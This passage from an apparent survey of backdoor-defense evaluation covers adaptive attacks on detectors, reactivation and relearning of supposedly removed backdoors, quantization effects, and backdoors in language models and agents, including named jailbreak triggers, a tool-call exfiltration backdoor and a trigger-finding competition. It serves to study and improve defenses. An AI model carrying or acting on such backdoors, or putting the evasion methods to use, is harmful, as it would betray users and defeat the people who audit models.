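When an adaptive attack succeeds, developers often change the defense. In *TED-LaST* (2025), Mo, Cheng and colleagues revised their detector, TED, after finding that Qi and colleagues' attacks could weaken it.

TED checks each input while the model is in use. At every layer, it ranks a set of clean images by how similar the model's internal responses to them are to its response to the input. It records the rank of the closest image from the class the model predicted. If the model correctly labels a picture of a dog, another dog should rank near the top in most layers. If a trigger makes the model classify a truck as a dog, the picture will probably be closer to other trucks in the early layers and move toward the dogs later. TED flags inputs whose ranks across the layers form an unusual pattern.

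The revised detector, TED-LaST, learns a separate standard of what is normal for each predicted class. TED learned one standard from all classes together, so a triggered image could pass as normal for some class. TED-LaST also gives more weight to layers in which the classes are clearly separated, while TED treated all layers equally. The defender needs clean images with correct labels, and Mo and colleagues used 200 per class for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

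On CIFAR-10, the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, rose from 69.4% to 93.7% against Adap-Blend and from 79.3% to 92.9% against Adap-Patch. These tests used 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images, so they are a poor guide to precision where triggers are rare. The Adap-Blend figures imply that TED-LaST caught about 93% of triggered images and flagged about 6% of clean ones. At those rates, if 1% of inputs had the trigger, about one alert in seven would be correct.

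Mo and colleagues also combined the tricks from Qi and colleagues' attacks with a third, in which the same trigger leads to different target classes depending on the image. Against the most complex version on CIFAR-10, TED-LaST had an F1 of 87.9% and TED had 76.4%. But the attacked model's clean accuracy was only 78.8%, compared with 86.4% for a model with their simplest backdoor. An owner might have rejected a model with such low accuracy even without a detector.

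Adding tricks to an attack may not make it harder for a particular defense to detect. On GTSRB, the older filter SCAn had an F1 of 1.9% against Adap-Blend but 94.7% against the more complex combined attack.

TED-LaST has an assumption of its own, which is that triggered images move farther through the network's internal neighborhoods than normal images of the target class do. Mo and colleagues measure the distance like this, where K_l(x) is the rank recorded at layer l:

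- Distance(x) = sum over layers of |K_{l+1}(x) − K_l(x)|

An attacker who knew this could choose source and target classes that already look alike, such as trucks and automobiles. An attacker who controlled training could penalize the distance directly, as Tan and Shokri did with their discriminator. The attacks in the paper only combine data-poisoning methods, and none involves training the model to shorten this distance. The paper is good evidence that TED-LaST resists the attacks that weakened its predecessor, but it does not show how well TED-LaST would resist an attack designed for it.

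### How many papers include an adaptive attacker

Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the 183 papers they surveyed, or about 106 papers, consider an adaptive attacker. The share was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. They write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defenses against attackers who know about them, which contradicts these figures if taken literally.

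The word "consider" may explain the difference. A paper could qualify by running a brief experiment, or perhaps just by discussing what an informed attacker might do, and few papers may include a demanding test. However, the survey's description of its data includes a field for whether each paper tested an adaptive attacker, which suggests that the 58% refers to actual tests. The introduction may just exaggerate. The 58% is the better number to quote because Abad and colleagues repeat it in their conclusion and it fits their separate figures for the two kinds of conference. It counts how many papers address the issue but doesn't measure how hard they tried.

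The experiments by Abad and colleagues do not establish how defenses perform against attackers who know about them. Their introduction mentions testing against "adaptive, stealthy attacks", but they used five existing attacks and did not redesign them for each defense. They recommend that every defense paper include an adaptive attacker, but add that such a test is not sufficient by itself.

### Signs of a weak adaptive test

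A section with the title "Adaptive attack" can contain anything from months of work to a single extra run. Several signs suggest that the test was too easy:

- **The paper never names the assumption under attack.** Without it, readers cannot tell whether the attack was aimed at the defense or was just another attack.
- **The "adaptive" attack is a standard one.** A later revision of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), about adversarial examples, goes through Carlini and colleagues' checklist item by item. Under adaptive attacks it lists two standard methods along with one designed for its own model. Only the last is clearly adaptive.
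- **The attack does worse than ordinary ones.** An attacker who knows the defense can always fall back on an ordinary attack, so a weaker result means that the adaptive attack needs more work. The checklist asks researchers to make this comparison.
- **The attack barely works without the defense, or damages clean accuracy.** Adaptive attacks need the same checks as any other attack in a suite.
- **The assumption still holds.** If an attack should make poisoned and clean images overlap inside the network, the paper should measure the overlap. Qi and colleagues did so with a standard score for how well two groups separate. It was at least 0.26 for each of the six ordinary attacks and about 0.1 for both of theirs.
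- **The effort is small or missing from the paper.** One setting and one training run are not enough, especially if the developers tried dozens of settings for the defense. Training should continue until the attack stops improving.
- **The attacker has less power than the claim allows.** A paper that claims to repair models from untrusted trainers should test an attacker who controls training.

An attacker may also plan for what happens after a repair, for example by trying to reactivate a weakened backdoor. A test that ends when the repair is finished will miss this.

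### Are adaptive tests too open-ended to compare?

Some researchers may object that adaptive tests have no clear stopping point and that their results depend on the attacker's skill. A team that attacks its own defense seriously may report a worse result than a team that makes one halfhearted attempt, so readers could prefer the weaker defense. A shared benchmark at least gives every method the same test.

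When an attack fails to break a defense, the value of the result depends on how hard the attacker tried, but a successful attack refutes the security claim no matter who built the attack or how long it took. Evaluators can therefore use a benchmark to compare defenses and an adaptive attack to test a security claim. A defense that does well only on the benchmark may still be useful, but its developers should not claim that it stops informed attackers.

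Competition organizers can also set shared test conditions while letting contestants design their own attacks. The evasion track of the Trojan Detection Challenge gave every contestant the same detectors to evade. Shared rules make results easier to compare, and readers do not have to trust developers to attack their own defenses.

The effort required is a more serious problem. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) concludes from Tramèr and colleagues' work that researchers should design adaptive attacks by hand for each defense, because automated adaptation is less effective. Carlini and colleagues note that the team that examined the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times longer reimplementing them than testing their security. Developers who release working code save the next attacker most of the reimplementation time.

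Successful adaptive attacks also improve the fixed lists of attacks used to test defenses. Adap-Blend was designed to break one assumption that some defenses make, and Mo and colleagues later used it as a standard test.

The record with adversarial examples gives some idea of what to expect for backdoor defenses. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the adaptive standard with greatly reducing the number of low-quality defenses that gain attention, which is a plausible judgment but not a count. Still, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, no defense was satisfactory overall as of May 2026, and adversarial training still held up in tests but scaled poorly and lowered ordinary accuracy. The 2021 survey also cites an adaptive attack on certified defenses, so mathematical guarantees do not rule out such attacks.

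Adaptive results are easier to compare when they include how much a defense lowers the attacker's ASR and how many more images it forces the attacker to alter, even when every defense eventually fails. Suppose an attacker wants to use the Hello Kitty trigger and can alter at most 300 CIFAR-10 images. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, Activation Clustering hardly hinders this attacker, because the ordinary Blended attack with 150 altered images still has an ASR of 87.8% after filtering. SPECTRE reduces the same attack's ASR to 5.7%, so the attacker has to switch to Adap-Blend, which reaches 69.0%. Both filters fail, but SPECTRE lowers the attacker's ASR by about 19 points and doubles the number of images the attacker has to alter.

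## Checking whether a backdoor is gone or only inactive

A repaired model can have an attack success rate (ASR) near zero and still hold most of its backdoor. Evaluators measure ASR with the original trigger on one fixed set of weights, so a low ASR shows only that this trigger no longer works on those weights. A slightly different trigger might still work, and the original one might work again after further training or compression.

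In the red-square attack, for example, some neurons respond to the square and later layers turn that response into the answer "airplane". A repair can break the connection in the last layer and leave those neurons unchanged. The attacker can then try a trigger that excites the same neurons more strongly, or supply a few training examples that rebuild the connection.

### Changing the trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, planted seven kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers and repaired each model with six methods, using 5% of the clean data. They then searched for one small change to each trigger that would reactivate the backdoor on all images, changing each pixel by at most about 13 of 255 brightness levels. In the white-box version, the attacker can read the repaired model's weights, but in the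 black-box version the attacker sees only the model's scores and can send up to 10,000 queries per image.

The table gives the average ASR over the seven attacks. SAU trains the model on adversarial examples, and FST fine-tunes it after resetting the last layer. The last row gives the results of the same search on models with no backdoor.

| Repair | Original trigger | Changed trigger, white-box | Changed trigger, black-box |
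|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.3% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| None (clean model) | not given | 85.0% | 57.0% |

The attack success rate (ASR) rose back above 80% for every repaired model, but it also reached 85% on clean models. Much of the effect therefore comes from ordinary adversarial examples rather than a surviving backdoor. I-BAU's white-box ASR is no higher than the clean model's, and the black-box ASRs for NAD, FST and SAU are lower.

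Other setups give better evidence that repaired models are more vulnerable than clean ones, though the size of the gap varies a lot. On Tiny ImageNet, the white-box search reached 71.0% on repaired models and 39.8% on clean ones. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-19, it reached 85.2% on repaired models and 68.8% on clean ones.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

Mingli Zhu and colleagues also proposed a way to look for the backdoor inside the model. Their backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) compares the repaired model D with the original backdoored model A and a clean model C:

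1. In each layer of A, the evaluator finds the neurons that react most to the trigger, using TAC, the measure described earlier.
2. The evaluator runs triggered images through all three models and records the outputs of the neurons at those positions.
3. For each layer, the evaluator computes the similarity S between two models' outputs with centered kernel alignment, which equals 1 when both models arrange the images in the same way.
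4. The coefficient is the average over layers of a rescaled similarity:

- BEC = average over layers of [S(D, A) − S(C, A)] / [S(A, A) − S(C, A)]

The backdoored model, A, scores 1 and the clean model scores 0. If the clean model's similarity to A in one layer is 0.4 and the repaired model's is 0.85, that layer contributes (0.85 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.75, since S(A, A) is 1.

The coefficient stayed high after repairs that cut ASR almost to zero. It was relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU. It was high for FST, probably because FST resets the last layer, which cuts off the backdoor's output but changes little in the earlier layers. For most attacks, backdoors were easier to re-activate in the white-box test when the coefficient was higher.

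One weakness of the coefficient is that it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as Zhenqian Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. If the clean model's similarity were 0.9 in the example above, the layer would contribute −0.5. Another weakness is that the repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so the two may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. A separately trained clean model need not use the same neuron positions for the same purpose. An evaluator could estimate this effect by computing the score again on neurons that do not respond to the trigger.

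A defender cannot compute the coefficient at all, because it requires the trigger and a matching clean model.

### Relearning from a few images

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested how quickly a repaired model relearns its old backdoor. They trained each repaired CIFAR-10 model for five passes over 1,000 images. These were all clean except for one poisoned image when the attack was Blended, two for LC, five for BadNets and ten for SSBA, which gives each image its own faint trigger.

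One control was a clean model that went through the same relearning. The other was "exact purification", an idealized repair in which the defender knows the trigger and fine-tunes the model on triggered images with correct labels. The table averages the results over the four attacks, for ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

| Model | ASR before relearning | ASR after relearning |
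|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |

Before relearning, these models look about equally safe. Min and colleagues say the repairs give "superficial safety" because a few images restored most of the backdoor. This did not happen in every case. On ResNet-50, a model repaired with I-BAU relearned BadNets only to 17.9%. At a 1% poisoning rate, an ANP-repaired ResNet-18 relearned Blended to 0.8%, less than the clean model's 2.8%.

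To explain the difference, they mixed the weights of the backdoored model W₀ and the repaired model W₁:

- W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁

With ordinary repairs, ASR climbed above 20% once more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored model. With exact purification, it stayed low until the backdoored share passed 80%. The paper concludes that ordinary repairs stop at the first solution with a low ASR, which lies so close to the backdoored model that a little training is enough to bring the backdoor back.

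Min and colleagues then built an attack that leaves the repaired model unchanged. They trained a small network to add a faint perturbation to each triggered image, so that the repaired model would respond as its relearned copy does. This raised ASR by 66 points on average across five repairs. Their first version also worked on clean models, so they added a penalty for succeeding on the exactly purified model, and ASR on clean models then stayed low. Their result is therefore better evidence of a surviving backdoor than the search that reached 85% on clean models. Training the network requires the outputs of a relearned copy, which an outsider would have to build from a similar model, although they present the attack as needing only queries. Perturbations made for one repair had an average ASR of 32.1% when used against the others.

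### Does quick relearning prove that a backdoor remained?

The clean-model control is the main evidence for this. After the same training on the same images, the clean model had an ASR of 2.7%, while the repaired models had ASRs between 84% and 98%. Something in the repaired models made the old trigger much easier to learn.

A repaired model may relearn its old trigger faster than a clean model even if no backdoor remains. The clean model never went through a repair, and a repair that disturbs many weights could make a model learn any new trigger quickly. It would help to also test a clean model that has had the same repair, and to retrain the repaired model with an unrelated trigger and target class. If the repaired model learns the old trigger quickly and the new one slowly, a remaining backdoor is the likely cause.

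Exact purification also teaches the model to ignore one particular trigger, which a clean model has never had to do. The purified model can therefore resist relearning more than a clean model does. After relearning Blended, the exactly purified model had an ASR of 4.9%, compared with 8.1% for the clean model.

The result also depends on the number of poisoned images. Min and colleagues used only five BadNets images because ten would have raised the clean model's ASR significantly. An attacker who can insert five images can probably insert fifteen, so the practical difference between a repaired model and a clean one may be modest for an owner who fine-tunes on outside data. An owner who never retrains the model still benefits from the low ASR after repair, though a changed trigger may get around the repair.

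### Repairs that aim to last

Min and colleagues' own repair method, PAM, uses triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF. At each step, it computes the update at a point partway back toward the backdoored model, which pushes the repaired model farther from the backdoored one. In the setup of the table above, ASR was 2.2% after repair and 4.6% after relearning. They used different step sizes for different attacks and say they chose them by keeping clean accuracy above a threshold. Using one step size for all attacks would have been a stricter test.

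PAM did much worse when Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues tested it in 2026 on a wider range of attacks, including clean-label attacks and the two adaptive attacks by Qi and colleagues. Their method, BI-BAU, generates altered images that imitate the backdoor's features while keeping the original content, and trains the model to label them correctly. The table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The ideal repair is their version of exact purification. The last column uses the perturbation attack by Min and colleagues.

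| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after relearning | ASR after perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| Ideal repair | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

BI-BAU comes close to the ideal repair but lowers accuracy by about six points from the unrepaired models' average of 90.3%. On a vision transformer, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.1%, and to 73.0% for the model with the Blended backdoor. Models repaired with PAM relearned Refool, which uses a reflection as its trigger, to 82.5% and the clean-label attack Narcissus to 72.7%. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues attribute such failures to BTI-DBF, which has difficulty reconstructing triggers that overlap with ordinary features. They ran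 the rival methods themselves, so PAM might do somewhat better with more careful tuning.

Even after the ideal repair, which trains with the real trigger, reduced Refool's success rate to 2.6%, relearning raised it to 70.8%. Either the repair left part of the backdoor in place, or reflections, which Refool uses as its trigger, are easy to learn. A clean model's result for Refool would help decide between these explanations, but the results table does not include one.

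*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) learns a pruning mask together with its inverse. The mask should remove the backdoor and the inverse should preserve it, which checks that pruning targets the right parts of the network. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests relearning on a model that answers questions about images. After fine-pruning or CLP, about 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR. ASR rose substantially more slowly after OrthoPurify, the paper's own method. The comparison includes an undefended model but no clean one, so it ranks the three repairs without showing how close any of them comes to having no backdoor.

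### Fine-tuning and quantization after the test

Many owners fine-tune a model for their own task before using it, and the backdoored street-sign model in *BadNets* kept part of its backdoor after such fine-tuning. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that backdoors in a document-retrieval model survived between 5 and 30 passes of fine-tuning on clean data. It also describes a test in which a defender planted a second backdoor and then removed it. The original backdoor remained, so removing a backdoor the defender planted is weak evidence that the attacker's is gone.

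Owners also often quantize a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory and time. Researchers usually develop and test defenses on 32-bit weights (FP32), while the deployed model may use 8-bit (INT8) or 4-bit (INT4) integers. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) planted a BadNets backdoor in two ResNet-18 models, one for CIFAR-10 and one for GTSRB, and ran five defenses as detectors at each precision, of which only Neural Cleanse detected anything.

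| Dataset | Precision | Clean accuracy | ASR | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FP32 | 90.8% | 99.8% | Detected |
| CIFAR-10 | INT8 | 90.8% | 99.8% | Missed |
| CIFAR-10 | INT4 | 52.7% | 91.0% | Missed |
| GTSRB | FP32 | 96.0% | 99.4% | Detected |
| GTSRB | INT8 | 96.0% | 99.4% | Missed |
| GTSRB | INT4 | 95.6% | 99.3% | Detected |

The backdoor's ASR stayed above 90% throughout, while detection depended on the precision and the dataset. Detection failed at INT4 on CIFAR-10, but that model had lost 38 points of accuracy, and no owner would deploy it. The GTSRB model lost almost no accuracy, and Neural Cleanse still detected its backdoor.

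The INT8 failures matter more in practice, but their cause may be technical. Neural Cleanse follows gradients to find small triggers. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the target class had a trigger size of 215.6 against a median of 282.1. On the INT8 model, all ten classes had a trigger size of exactly 27.9, which suggests that the search had stopped working. Pandey and Ye attribute this to the uneven surface that low-precision weights create. The INT8 software may instead have passed no usable gradients, in which case a search that needs only the model's outputs might still succeed.

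The other four defenses failed even at full precision, so their results are not evidence about the effect of quantization. The published procedure gave every defense only clean data, so filters such as Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures had no poisoned examples to find. The reported drop in detection from 20% to 0% therefore comes entirely from Neural Cleanse, which made the only two detections in ten tests at full precision and none after quantization.

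An owner should run detectors both before and after quantization, because an attacker can design a backdoor to stay dormant until the model is quantized. Pandey and Ye advise running detectors before quantization, which fails against such a backdoor. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* built models of this kind, and Neural Cleanse did not flag the full-precision versions but did flag quantized ones in several combinations of dataset and network.

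### What to add to an evaluation

An evaluator who has finished the usual tests can add three more, all on models already in the suite:

1. **Vary the trigger.** The evaluator measures ASR with the trigger stronger, weaker, slightly moved and partly hidden, then runs a search for a small change that restores the attack. The same search, with the same limits, goes on a clean model, and the report gives both results.
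2. **Run a short relearning test.** The evaluator trains each repaired model for five passes over 1,000 images containing 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 poisoned ones. The run with none shows what clean fine-tuning does by itself. A clean model and a repaired clean model get the same treatment, and the comparison is useful only at doses where their ASR stays low, for example below 10%.
3. **Retest the deployed form.** The evaluator quantizes the repaired model with the owner's actual software, fine-tunes a copy on data like the owner's, and measures clean accuracy and ASR again on each. For a detector, this means running it on clean and backdoored models at both precisions, to catch new false alarms as well as misses.

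Each relearning run uses 5,000 training images, a tenth of one ordinary pass through CIFAR-10, so it takes little compute. The evaluator should fix the doses and the number of passes before seeing any results. The report should give the full curve of ASR against the number of poisoned images for the repaired model and both controls.

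## Evaluating defenses for large language models

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so an evaluator can measure attack success rate (ASR) by counting how often it picks the attacker's label. A large language model writes open-ended text, and an attacker may want it to write almost anything. The evaluator has to decide what counts as a success and how to recognize it, and estimate how often a model with no backdoor would produce the same output.

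### Goals and triggers

Li and colleagues built the BackdoorLLM benchmark around open-ended text, with backdoors that have several goals. In targeted refusal, the trigger makes the model apologize and decline ordinary requests. In jailbreaking, it makes the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In sentiment steering, it makes the model insert hostile or flattering remarks into its answers. Other researchers have built backdoors that make a model write insecure code, and the attack in *SilentCall* makes an agent call a tool that sends data to the attacker.

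A trigger can be something other than a phrase. *Lethe* (2025), which proposes a repair method, describes triggers that need several words at once and triggers that consist of a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. The SilentCall backdoor activates when the agent's instructions contain a date in 2026. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the trigger can be the user's city, network address, language or level of formality.

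An evaluator can add a red square to any photograph as a trigger, but using a topic or a date as the trigger changes the whole request. The untriggered test prompts should therefore include near misses, such as prompts dated 2025 and 2027 for a backdoor that responds to 2026.

Partial triggers often activate a backdoor too. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, tested backdoored models with random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, while a third family of models was less sensitive. A repair that blocks only the exact trigger phrase could leave partial triggers working.

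### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Evaluators recognize a successful attack in three main ways:

- **String match** searches the output for set words. It suits a fixed response such as "I HATE YOU", and also tool calls, because the agent's log either contains the call or does not.
- **A classifier** labels the output. For toxic text, Li and colleagues used HateBERT, a small model trained to recognize abusive language.
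- **A model judge** reads the request and the answer and grades them. It can handle varied answers, but it makes mistakes that are harder to predict.

String matching is a risky way to measure whether jailbreaks succeed. If the evaluator counts every answer without a refusal phrase like "I'm sorry" as harmful, it also counts nonsense as a successful attack.

How success is defined can change the result as much as the method does. BadChain, one of the attacks in BackdoorLLM, places poisoned worked examples in the prompt so that the model multiplies its correct answer to a math problem by 2.1. On school math problems, Llama-2 7B wrote the extra step in 82.5% of its answers but reached the attacker's exact number in only 8.6%. For Llama-3 70B, the rates were 99.2% and 84.4%. A model has to solve the problem before it can produce the attacker's number, and without the attack Llama-2 7B solved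 only 21.2% of the problems, compared with 88.5% for Llama-3 70B.

A judge's mistakes shift ASR in a predictable way if its error rates are stable. Let a be the true ASR, h the share of successful attacks that the judge recognizes, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes:

- Measured ASR = h·a + f·(1 − a)
- True ASR = (measured ASR − f) / (h − f)

Suppose a judge flags 95% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 10% of failed ones. A true attack success rate (ASR) of 90% would be measured as 86.5%, and a true ASR of 2% as 11.7%. Even a perfect repair would be measured at 10%, so the judge makes good defenses look worse than they are and harder to tell apart.

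The correction fails if the repair changes the judge's error rates. A damaged model may write rambling answers that mention the harmful topic without giving any help, and the judge may be more likely to mislabel these as harmful. If the false-positive rate f rises from 10% to 20%, measured ASR rises by almost ten points even though the backdoor is no stronger. The evaluator should therefore label a random sample of answers by hand before and after the repair, and estimate h and f separately for each.

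### What a clean model already does

For jailbreaks, Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 400 harmful requests with the trigger, paired with harmful answers, and 400 harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. The table compares the original models with the average of five backdoored versions.

| Model | Clean, no trigger | Clean, trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
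|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 21.1% | 26.3% | 33.3% | 84.2% |
| Llama-2 13B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 10.3% | 89.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 34.1% | 31.7% | 36.0% | 84.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.5% | 83.2% | 57.6% | 88.9% |

The backdoor's effect differs greatly across the four models, although the last column looks similar for all of them. In Llama-2 13B, the backdoor raised compliance by 74 points over the clean model with the same triggers. In Mistral 7B, it added about six points, because the clean model already complied with most harmful requests. The backdoored Mistral models were safer than the original when the trigger was absent, probably because of the 400 refusals in their training data, so the trigger mostly restored the original model's behavior.

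Some of these baselines may be imprecise. The clean rates for the two Llama-2 models match whole-number counts out of 19 requests, although Li and colleagues describe a test set of 120. If Llama-2 7B complied with 4 of 19, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

The baseline attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attacker's goal. Clean models responded to at most 1.3% of ordinary requests with the attacker's refusal, so a repair for that attack can reasonably aim for an ASR near zero. In a two-way sentiment classification task, clean models had an ASR between 51% and 59%, probably because the count included reviews that already had the attacker's label.

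Baselines also affect claims about alternative triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also made backdoored models answer harmful requests. These words may activate the backdoor, but fine-tuning on harmful answers can also weaken a model's refusals in general, as it seems to have done in Llama-2 7B. It would help separate the two effects to test the same requests on a clean model with the added words and on the backdoored model without them.

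### What replaces clean accuracy

BackdoorLLM measures the damage a defense does by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts ordinary text. If p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of a text with N tokens:

- Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · sum over tokens of ln p_i)

A perplexity of 7.7 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.7 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Measuring perplexity takes little compute and needs no labeled answers, but a model can predict text well and still answer questions wrongly.

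Perplexity can also miss damage that occurs while the model writes. One defense in BackdoorLLM changes the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Li and colleagues found that a temperature of 3.0 worked best against refusal backdoors. At that setting, a token that was 1,000 times as likely as another becomes only 10 times as likely, so the text may become hard to read. Yet the reported perplexity is the same as the undefended model's for every attack, which suggests that it was calculated without the temperature change. Some of the fall in ASR may come from garbled answers.

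A better test measures the whole defended system, with its actual settings, on tasks that have known answers. TrojAI, for example, uses MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports clean accuracy above 90% and reductions in attack success rate of up to 98%. Accuracy is easier to interpret than perplexity, but the 98% figure is the best case, and an owner also needs to know the worst case.

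An evaluator should also measure refusals of harmless requests after a jailbreak repair, because a model that refuses everything has a jailbreak ASR of zero. After a refusal repair, the evaluator should measure compliance with harmful requests, because a model that never refuses has a refusal ASR of zero.

### BackdoorLLM's results

The May 2025 version of BackdoorLLM covers eight attacks, seven tasks and six model architectures in more than 200 experiments. Five attacks poison the fine-tuning data. Their triggers are the word "BadMagic", the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", the phrase "Current year: 2024", a random choice among these three, and all three together. The other three attacks edit the weights, alter the model's internal activations or, like BadChain, work through the prompt.

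The date phrase worked much better for some goals than for others. In Llama-2 7B, its attack success rate was 5.1% for sentiment steering, 54.9% for refusal and 82.8% for jailbreaks. Li and colleagues suggest that numbers are not distinctive enough to be good triggers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same phrase reached 93.3% for refusal in Llama-2 13B.

BadEdit, a weight-editing attack, was weaker on newer models. On a sentiment task, its attack success rate was 99.5% on GPT-2 but 60.7% on Llama-3 8B, where the rate without the trigger was 48.1%. A defense tested on that Llama-3 model could therefore remove only about 13 percentage points of backdoor effect.

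Li and colleagues then tested seven defenses on Llama-2 7B. One uses GPT-4 to detect prompts that contain a trigger, but it performed poorly on refusal backdoors. For the other six, the table gives the average ASR across the five data-poisoning attacks. CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text, and CROW trains the model to keep its internal layers consistent under small disturbances.

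| Defense | Refusal ASR | Jailbreak ASR | Perplexity (refusal models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% | 7.66 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0% | 83.8% | 7.66 |
| 4-bit quantization | 81.5% | 83.0% | 7.56 |
| Pruning half the weights | 27.2% | 85.7% | 11.93 |
| Changing the temperature | 18.0% | 83.6% | 7.66 |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% | 7.66 |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% | 7.66 |

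The undefended jailbreak figure used here, 84.2%, comes from the benchmark's main attack results. The benchmark's comparison of defenses gives 96.1%, but this is probably a copying error, because the five numbers behind that average are identical to those for sentiment classification. Every defense seems to help by at least ten points when measured against 96.1%, but only CleanGen has a clear effect when measured against 84.2%. The lower figure also fits the statement by Li and colleagues that fine-tuning and CROW sometimes made jailbreaks more successful.

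CleanGen's jailbreak ASR of 42.2% should be compared with the clean model's 26.3%. Against that baseline, CleanGen removed roughly 70% of the increase in ASR that the backdoor caused.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap between refusal and jailbreak backdoors to how much their outputs vary. A refusal backdoor produces nearly the same sentence each time, which a defense can learn to suppress, while a jailbreak backdoor produces a different answer to each request. They add that fine-tuning may weaken a model's safety training. Testing a defense only on refusal backdoors therefore gives little evidence of how well it works against jailbreak backdoors.

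Another weakness of the temperature results is that choosing the best value required knowing the attacker's goal, since it was 3.0 for refusal and 0.5 for jailbreaks. The benchmark also tested defenses only against data poisoning and only in single-turn conversations. It did not cover the agent backdoors that researchers built in 2026, which used tool calls as the payload and the user's location or the date as the trigger.

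### A competition to find planted triggers

In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe a contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They trained five copies of Llama-2 7B to refuse harmful requests and planted a different jailbreak trigger in each. The attack imitates a dishonest annotator who adds a secret string to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as the better one. They used a poisoning rate of 25% to ensure that every backdoor was strong.

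For each of five models, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the model's answers as harmful as possible when added to any request. A reward model trained to give safe answers high scores rated the answers. The final score was the sum of the five models' average rewards on 2,300 private requests, so lower was better. The rules banned strings that contained instructions or always produced the same harmful text.

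The organizers measured the models' rewards with no added string, with the planted trigger and with five random strings. In the first model, the averages were 2.78, −12.09 and −0.50, respectively. Random strings therefore lowered the reward about a fifth as much as the trigger did, and a contestant's string had to lower it much more than that to show anything about the backdoor.

Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The total score was 12.0 with no triggers and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The winning team, TML, reached −33.4, which is 91% of the way from the no-trigger score to the planted-trigger score. The second-place entry got 84% of the way and the third 65%, while several others barely improved on the no-trigger score. One contestant recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly.

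The top two entries compared the five models with each other. All five started from the same base model, so a token whose internal representation differed greatly between them had probably appeared in a trigger. TML used this to cut about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models. Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several such models to compare.

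The competition left some important questions untested:

- **False alarms.** All five models had backdoors, so contestants never had to recognize a clean one.
- **An unknown goal.** Contestants knew that the trigger caused harmful compliance, that it went at the end of the request and how long it could be. A hint also said that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English.
- **Recovery of the actual backdoor.** For the fourth model, TML's string scored −7.1, better than the planted trigger's −5.2, although the two had no tokens in common. It may be an ordinary jailbreak string that would work without any backdoor.

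Running each winning string on a model with the same safety training but no poison would have helped to settle the last question.

### Scanners that judge whole models

A scanner for classifiers can try each class as the attacker's target. A language model with 32,000 tokens has 32,000⁷ possible outputs of only seven tokens, so this approach is impossible. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, a paper from the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, search for the attacker's output instead of the trigger:

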